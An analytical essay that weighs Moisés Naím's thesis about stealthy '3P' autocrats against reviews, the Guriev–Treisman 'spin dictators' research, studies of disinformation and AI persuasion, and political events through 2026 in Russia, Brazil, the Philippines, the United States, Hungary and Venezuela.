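Evidence that Russia ran these operations isn't enough to support such a strong claim. Voters also have to see the material and change what they think or do because of it. The reviewer for the *New York Journal of Books* comes closest to giving a reason to think they do, describing how a false story can spread from private accounts to a site such as Breitbart and then to Fox News, at which point other journalists may feel compelled to mention it. The reviewer also says that if one bot in a hundred sways somebody, the Internet Research Agency, which ran Russia's fake accounts, has succeeded.

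But the one-in-a-hundred figure is a supposition, and an operation can be worthwhile for Russia without changing an election. Naím himself says that the Kremlin exploited an existing "social fault line" in Catalonia. The experiments on X don't show how much the Kremlin widened it, because they didn't isolate Russian accounts.

Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on moved users' views of the war in Ukraine toward the Kremlin's by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. They attribute this mainly to conservative content and the activists whom users began to follow. A ranking system in California can evidently shift opinion in Russia's favor, so such a shift isn't evidence that Russian bots caused it.

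### Surveillance, police and the pandemic

Governments use surveillance to find out who is organizing a protest or leaking documents. Unlike the other tools, it works without changing anyone's mind. Deibert argues that the data that companies collect to sell advertisements are a "valuable proxy for authoritarian control". Facebook, for instance, has patented methods for judging users' personalities from their posts and for inferring whether they are in a relationship. An autocrat with access to such data wouldn't need to build his own surveillance system.

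Surveillance comes into Naím's account mainly through the pandemic, the subject of the tenth chapter. According to Kuo, Naím says leaders around the world cancelled elections, controlled information about the virus and monitored the public more closely. Governments had real medical reasons for some of this, which made the pandemic so useful to autocrats. An unusual number postponed elections in 2020, and Naím thinks the health pretext was "credible enough to be useful" to those with other motives.

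Naím's example of emergency powers is Hungary, where Orbán declared an emergency that had no limit in time or scope and let him rule by decree. Naím writes that such declarations "all but openly trumpeted their authoritarian intent", which is hard to reconcile with stealth. He also seems to overstate what Orbán gained. Tocqueville 21 summarizes him as saying that the emergency gave Orbán a justification to shut down parliament, but parliament kept meeting. It voted to end that emergency in June 2020, though the government declared another in November. Orbán's party already had two-thirds of the seats and could pass nearly any law, so ruling by decree mostly saved him time.

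The censorship is better evidence for Naím's argument. Governments banned stories about the virus as false, in the name of public health, and in a "suspiciously high proportion of cases" the stories exposed how badly those governments were handling it. Rulers who do this use worry about disinformation to justify silencing people who are telling the truth. This is a problem for Naím, who wants international rules against post-truth deception, because the people who draft such rules can't know who will enforce them.

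Trump and Bolsonaro fit the chapter less well. Naím says they told many falsehoods about the virus but, unlike the Chinese and Russian governments, seemed to believe some of the wildest themselves. If so, this wasn't the strategic confusion he calls post-truth. The pandemic also didn't have to end in more control. Naím hoped vaccines would restore trust in democratic governments, but Kuo points out that Americans divided along party lines over the vaccines too.

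All this assumes that what people believe matters. The reviewer for the *New York Journal of Books* doubts that it matters much in Russia and China, where "police crackdowns and long jail terms" do more than propaganda to keep most people in line. As evidence, the reviewer cites the thousands of Russians who were fleeing the country to avoid fighting in Ukraine, and who might outnumber those the army had conscripted.

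This is a good objection to counting Xi Jinping as a 3P autocrat. Naím told Democracy Paradox that Xi has used all three Ps, but discussed him among "pure dictators" who never needed to win an election. The objection is weaker for Russia, because a man who flees conscription may believe the war is just and still not want to die in it. Propaganda may also have helped Putin reach the point where he could jail so many people without losing power. The objection hardly applies to Hungary, where Orbán didn't use long jail terms to control his opponents.

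Propaganda and policing can also support each other. If propaganda leaves fewer people wanting to protest, the government has fewer to arrest, and surveillance helps it choose which ones. Neither Naím nor the reviewer offers a case in which a regime relaxed either propaganda or policing and kept the other, which would be needed to separate their effects.

### Artificial intelligence

Naím writes in the introduction on Macmillan's site that aspiring autocrats "have learned how to leverage" the arrival of artificial intelligence, but he gives no example there. The book came out nine months before ChatGPT, so he can't have meant the chatbots that most people now associate with the term. He more likely meant the systems that rank social media feeds.

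His later remarks are broad. In GZERO Media's Davos interview *Latin America Faces Perfect Storm for Nasty Politics*, he predicted that power would continue to be concentrated in "algorithms and leaders and their followers". But when the interviewer, Ian Bremmer, asked whether AI necessarily consolidates power, he said it does "both", because all technologies are double-edged swords. Like his claim that power disperses and concentrates at once, this answer is compatible with any outcome. He repeated the sword image in AS/COA's *Democracy Dialogues*, a talk on AI and Latin American democracy, adding that governments and activists can both use the technology. Asked what democracy activists should do, he recommended information, education and legislation, advice that could also have been given about radio.

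Naím's next book, *Charlatans*, was about deception more broadly. The Institute for the Study of Diplomacy (2025) announced it for October of that year, with a subtitle about how grifters, swindlers and hucksters "bamboozle the media, the markets, and the masses". His co-author, Quico Toro, discussed why people fall for charlatans on *The Good Fight with Yascha Mounk*. That question also bears on post-truth, since a leader's lies are of little use to him unless some people want to believe them.

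AI could in principle make persuasion personal and hard to notice, which would suit a stealthy autocrat. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave some participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

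The covert arguments may have failed partly because people seldom talk to a chatbot about economic policy. But that would limit an autocrat too, since he can't choose what people ask about. The experiment also measured persuasion on only one policy. Post-truth in Naím's sense aims to confuse people, which a chatbot might do without persuading them of anything. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments, which assign people to openly persuasive conversations, probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through one. Many people willingly watched Chávez's weekly broadcasts, but most of them presumably liked him already.

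## How the book was received and how its claims have held up since 2022

Reviewers liked Naím's portraits of political showmen such as Chávez and the number of countries he covered. Tocqueville 21 called the book "imaginative and wide-ranging" and praised it for including autocrats of the left as well as the right. Kirkus Reviews said the thesis "isn't new" but admired an "unusually comprehensive armada of facts". Publishers Weekly found the book "trenchant if familiar" because Anne Applebaum, Timothy Snyder and Yascha Mounk had already written about the same trend.

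In his *New Yorker* review, *How to Build a Twenty-first-Century Tyrant*, Adam Gopnik thought the best parts of the book were the profiles of second-tier figures, such as Beppe Grillo, the Italian comedian behind the Five Star Movement. Naím describes Grillo ranting about politicians, overconsumption and consumer rip-offs while grabbing audience members by the lapels. Grillo couldn't take office himself because his party barred candidates with criminal convictions and he had one for vehicular homicide. His movement formed a coalition with the far-right League, whose leader, Matteo Salvini, outsmarted him.

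### Old tools, new autocrats?

Gopnik found Naím less satisfying on history. He asks what separates Beppe Grillo from Benito Mussolini, or Chávez from the Peróns, since Mussolini also depended on charisma and Juan and Eva Perón had only a very vague ideology.

On Democracy Paradox, Naím agreed that populism, polarization and post-truth are ancient, but said that they now reinforce one another, that technology makes them stronger, and that they have spread across the world. His claim that they now reinforce one another is weak as evidence of something new, because Mussolini also used propaganda to set a pure people against its enemies and lied about both.

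The global spread is a better argument, and later research supports part of it. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey of the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, summarizes a study that counted 105 episodes of growing autocracy in 75 countries over 25 years. The study found this wave of autocracy longer, wider and deeper than the one in the 1930s. But the wave also includes military coups, so the spread of autocracy doesn't show that the three Ps have spread too.

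The method Naím describes has become common in this century, but it is older than he suggests. His best defense is the book's claim that today's aspiring autocrats are "duplicitous in ways their 20th century predecessors seldom needed to ...". That distinguishes them from Mussolini, who banned the other parties, but not from Perón, who won three presidential elections, had Congress impeach most of the Supreme Court and changed the constitution so that he could run again. Chávez did much the same half a century later.

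Gopnik acknowledges some differences between the old dictators and the new leaders. The old dictators cultivated distance. In *Triumph of the Will*, for example, Hitler descends to Nuremberg from the clouds. Chávez and Grillo were chummy and stayed on camera for hours, which fits the politics of fandom. Hitler and Stalin also had fixed enemies, whereas the new leaders attack multinational corporations one day and socialism the next. This supports Naím's view that populism is a technique that works with any ideology.

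### The comparison with *Spin Dictators*

Gopnik reviewed the book together with *Spin Dictators* (2022), in which the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman draw a similar contrast and test it with data. "Fear dictators" ruled through open terror, while "spin dictators" pretend to be democrats and so have to keep violence low enough to deny. Spin dictators jail opponents on charges of tax evasion or fraud, or, in one Turkish case, of faking a medical certificate.

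Guriev told Mounk in *Spin Dictators*, a podcast episode about his book with Treisman, that the two had looked at the numbers of political killings and political prisoners. They also compared speeches and found that spin dictators talk like democratic leaders and very differently from the old dictators. Gopnik reports another finding of theirs, that among countries with new authoritarian rulers, the share facing allegations of torturing political prisoners fell from 95 percent in the 1980s to 74 percent in the 2000s.

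Naím chose leaders who fit his description, so readers can't tell how common such leaders are among autocrats today or were in 1950. He also can't show that the three Ps (populism, polarization and post-truth) are the usual route to disguised autocracy. Guriev counts Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan among the successful spin dictators, and says that neither was a populist. Greece's Syriza, which many people call populist, left office after losing an election.

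Guriev mentions one study that supports Naím's argument. Moritz Schularick and two co-authors studied populist leaders over the past 100 years. On average, the rule of law and media freedom declined after these leaders took office, and the leaders tried to stay in power when their terms ended. The study is close to the test needed to assess Naím's argument, although it covers only populism, one of his three Ps.

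Guriev and Treisman had data, but events still overtook their account of Putin as a spin dictator. Within days of the invasion of Ukraine, the Russian authorities were arresting people for holding up blank sheets of paper. Because their definition depends on how much open violence a ruler uses, though, they could say when Putin stopped meeting it. Guriev describes spin dictatorship as a phase that may end in democracy or in a return to fear. He puts Chávez and Maduro in different categories, while Naím puts them in the same one, which hides a difference that mattered a great deal to Venezuelans.

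### Who counts as a 3P autocrat

Gopnik also doubts that Salvini, Chávez or Bolsonaro belong in a history of dictators, since voters often throw such leaders out. Naím, by contrast, draws parallels between such elected leaders and Xi Jinping. He said on Democracy Paradox that Xi's policies had sometimes been highly populist, and that his anti-corruption campaign had polarized China by jailing his critics and sparing his supporters.

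If using the three Ps is enough to qualify, the category excludes hardly anyone. It would include Grillo, who never held office, and probably most wartime governments. The *New York Journal of Books* reviewer thought the book's global survey "risks oversimplification", and this broad category is one example.

Naím's own test, whether a leader stealthily undermines checks and balances, is much better. In a newspaper column, he calls this process a coup in slow motion. The test excludes Grillo, as well as Xi, who had no independent courts to undermine and ended presidential term limits in 2018 through an open vote of the legislature. Naím can also use it to answer Gopnik, because a leader can spend years weakening the courts and still lose an election.

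The test depends on what a leader does in office, though, so it can't identify a 3P autocrat during his first campaign, when a warning would be most useful.

### Inevitability and the five battles

In her review for *The Washington Post*, Kuo found "a sense of inevitability" in Naím's narrative, in which so many conditions favour the autocrats and their methods at home look foolproof. Abroad, they back one another's security aims and sponsor fake non-governmental organizations.

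Naím insists that the outcome is open and ends with five battles for democrats to win. According to Tocqueville 21, he also advises them to pick their battles carefully, but his five leave out very little. They range from falsehoods to illiberalism and political cartels, a term that usually means established parties colluding to keep out competitors.

Kirkus Reviews thought that Naím's solutions tended toward "blue-sky visions". The battle he considers most critical, the one against falsehoods, is an example. Tocqueville 21 quotes him as saying that any strategy depends on "restoring the ability of citizens to differentiate truth from lies", but this goal leaves open who should do what to reach it.

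Naím also hopes that democracies will act together, which the battles against criminalized governments and foreign subversion would require. Autocracies have meanwhile become better at cooperating. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026) describes them as working together "no longer just in ad hoc ways". Because his plan relies on an alliance of democracies, Naím also needs to explain what happens when the strongest of them elects a 3P autocrat, as the United States did again in 2024.

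### What became of the leaders

The table shows what has happened to six of the leaders Naím discusses. The ratings come from V-Dem, which draws on the judgments of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections but weaker courts, legislatures or civil liberties than a liberal democracy.

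| Country | Leader | Since the book appeared | Rating at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Putin | Invaded Ukraine in 2022; still in power | Electoral autocracy |
| Brazil | Bolsonaro | Lost the 2022 election | Electoral democracy |
| Philippines | Duterte | Left office in 2022 when his term ended | Electoral autocracy |
| United States | Trump | Returned to office in 2025 | Electoral democracy |
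| Hungary | Orbán | Lost the April 2026 election | Electoral autocracy |
| Venezuela | Maduro | US forces captured him in January 2026 | Electoral autocracy |

Naím was most clearly wrong about war. He wrote that in this century it was "diplomatically untenable" for a country to send its forces openly into a neighbour's territory, and noted that Putin had given his earlier incursions into Ukraine a thin legal cover. Two days after the book came out, Putin launched the full-scale invasion. It was expensive for Russia. Guriev said later that year that about 1,200 companies had left the country and that its imports had fallen by about half. But high oil prices helped Putin pay for the war. Naím had taken the autocrats' need for disguise to be more permanent than it was, because that need lasts only as long as someone can punish a ruler severely enough for dropping the disguise.

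In Brazil, Bolsonaro used the method Naím describes but failed to keep power. He narrowly lost the October 2022 election, and his supporters stormed the Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court the following January. In 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup. Nord and colleagues list Brazil among the countries that have halted and reversed a slide toward autocracy. Its recovery fits Naím's 2020 claim that a country can recover from a single term of a bad populist government.

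In the Philippines, Duterte also served only one term, the constitutional limit, but no such recovery followed. V-Dem still rates the country an electoral autocracy. Its data show democracy there declining since the mid-2000s, a decade before he took office, so he can't be the only cause. He also fits the book poorly, because he left office on time and didn't rely on stealth. Naím accuses him of sponsoring "death squads", but Duterte boasted about killing criminals. In March 2025, Philippine police arrested him on a warrant from the International Criminal Court.

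Naím warned that no democracy could survive if Big Lies were "consistently rewarded with power". Trump won the 2024 election while still insisting that he had won in 2020. In his first year back in office, V-Dem's measure of congressional limits on the president fell by a third, to its lowest level in over a century. The United States also lost its rating as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years.

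All this fits Naím's account of what 3P autocrats want, but not his account of how they get it. Nord and colleagues write that countries in the current wave have typically taken about a decade to fall this far, and they compare the speed of this decline to that of some coups. Naím argues that people fail to resist because the change is gradual, like a frog in slowly warming water. If they also fail to resist when the change is this fast, they must have other reasons, such as loyalty to the leader or fear of the other party.

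The other main index shows a smaller fall. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) lowered the US score by three points to 81 out of 100, the lowest since these scores began in 2002. The two indexes disagree less than they seem to, because V-Dem also found that American elections had stayed sound. Freedom House adds that the country has lost 12 points in two decades, under presidents of both parties. Trump's actions can't explain that whole decline, some of which might be due to the gridlock Naím describes.

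Naím used Hungary's Viktor Orbán as his model of a leader who undermines democracy by stealth, so Orbán's defeat is the best evidence that such leaders don't inevitably keep power. On April 12, 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53 percent of the vote to 39 percent for Orbán's Fidesz. Some had feared that Orbán would declare a state of emergency before the vote, according to Laczó (2026), a contributor to the *Review of Democracy*. Mounk reports in *The Post-Populist Dilemma* that Orbán instead conceded within hours.

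Redei argues in *How Orbán Defeated Himself* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, that the rigged electoral system and the polarization that had kept Orbán in power led to his defeat. The system gave the largest party a far larger share of seats than of votes. When Tisza became the largest party, its 53 percent of the vote gave it more than two-thirds of the seats. Jones points out in *Orbán's overwhelming defeat is a huge victory for Hungary* (2026) that Orbán had used majorities of that size to rewrite the constitution, and Magyar can use his to repair the damage.

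The result fits Naím's argument that these rulers keep elections because they need the legitimacy, since elections also give voters a way to remove them. It fits his account of politics as fandom less well. Fans are supposed to stay with a losing team, but Magyar campaigned on the economy, the health system and the enrichment of Orbán's circle, and turnout reached almost 80 percent, a record for democratic Hungary, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Perhaps most of the 39 percent were fans, but other voters seem to have judged the government on its performance. Orbán also lost despite the disinformation in the campaign, which Laczó describes as full of fake accounts and "AI-generated horror".

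It is unclear how much other countries can learn from this. Review of Democracy's *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (2026) concludes that such regimes can be weaker than they look. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller is more cautious in *A Hungarian playbook for defeating populists?* (2026). He writes that the Orbáns and Erdoğans would have gone long ago if exposing corruption or uniting the opposition were enough. A comment from the Centre for European Reform in Freedom House's *After the election* (2026) attributes the result mainly to domestic causes, and mentions a stagnant economy and the importance of a charismatic challenger, neither of which democrats elsewhere can arrange.

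**Venezuela.** On January 3, 2026, US special forces seized Maduro at his compound in Caracas and took him to New York to face narcoterrorism charges (Morales-Arilla, 2026, *How Machado Can Steer Venezuela Toward Democracy*). His deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. She was still interim president in September, when she met Trump in New York (Zovatto, 2026, *La democracia ante su prueba decisiva*).

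The idea of a criminalized state helps explain why so little changed at first. If the state is the criminal organization, arresting its head leaves the organization in place. *Why the United States Shouldn't Run Venezuela*, in the Journal of Democracy, quotes Juan Miguel Matheus, who fears that the autocrats will hang on as "stewards of outside economic and strategic interests".

Other parts of the book have held up less well. The three Ps give no reason to expect one 3P autocrat to send soldiers to arrest another. The raid was also the second time in four years that a leader on Naím's list had openly used the kind of force Naím thought untenable. Maduro's allies failed to protect him, despite the book's claim that autocrats protect one another.

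### The figures and Naím's view in 2026

The latest global figures cover 2025, before Maduro's capture and Orbán's defeat. V-Dem finds that 74 percent of the world's people live in autocracies. It counts 18 countries becoming more democratic and 44 becoming more autocratic, down from a record 50 in 2021. Nord and colleagues warn against reading much into that drop. Russia and Turkey, for instance, left the list because they are now fully autocratic.

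According to Freedom House, freedom declined in 54 countries in 2025 and improved in 35. Only 21 percent of people live in countries it rates Free, compared with 46 percent two decades ago. Much of that fall comes from India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population and which Freedom House downgraded under Modi in 2021.

V-Dem's data support Naím's claim about the press, since 32 of the 44 governments have increased media censorship. They fit his claim about stealth less well. The number of closed autocracies, which don't hold multiparty elections for the head of government, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. Political torture has become substantially worse in 33 countries over the past decade, so the move toward milder methods that Guriev and Treisman measured may have reversed.

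Freedom House's long-term figures also bear on Kuo's complaint about inevitability. Of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free throughout. Of the 59 it rated Partly Free, 19 have since become Not Free and only 9 have become Free. Most full democracies have therefore lasted, while partial ones have been much more likely to decline. Naím's theory would be stronger if he gave this difference more weight.

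Pablo Blázquez (2026), in *Democracy does not disappear overnight; it is first hollowed out from within*, interviewed Naím for the Spanish magazine *Ethic*. The interview appeared three weeks after Orbán lost Hungary's election. Naím thought liberal democracy could still be saved in some countries but probably not in others. He gave the example of Orbán's Hungary, where democracy had become "little more than an electoral charade", and added, "Let us see what happens now!"

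He was also unsure about Venezuela, where he saw a "surprising transition" under Trump and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio. He welcomed the effort to revive the oil industry but was troubled by the slow release of political prisoners. He recommended more democracy and better education to counter nationalism and xenophobia, advice that is no more specific than the five battles.

Naím summed up the state of the world by repeating the thesis of *The End of Power*, including the claim that power has become easier to lose. Orbán and Maduro had both just lost power, but Orbán had governed for 16 years and Maduro for almost 13.
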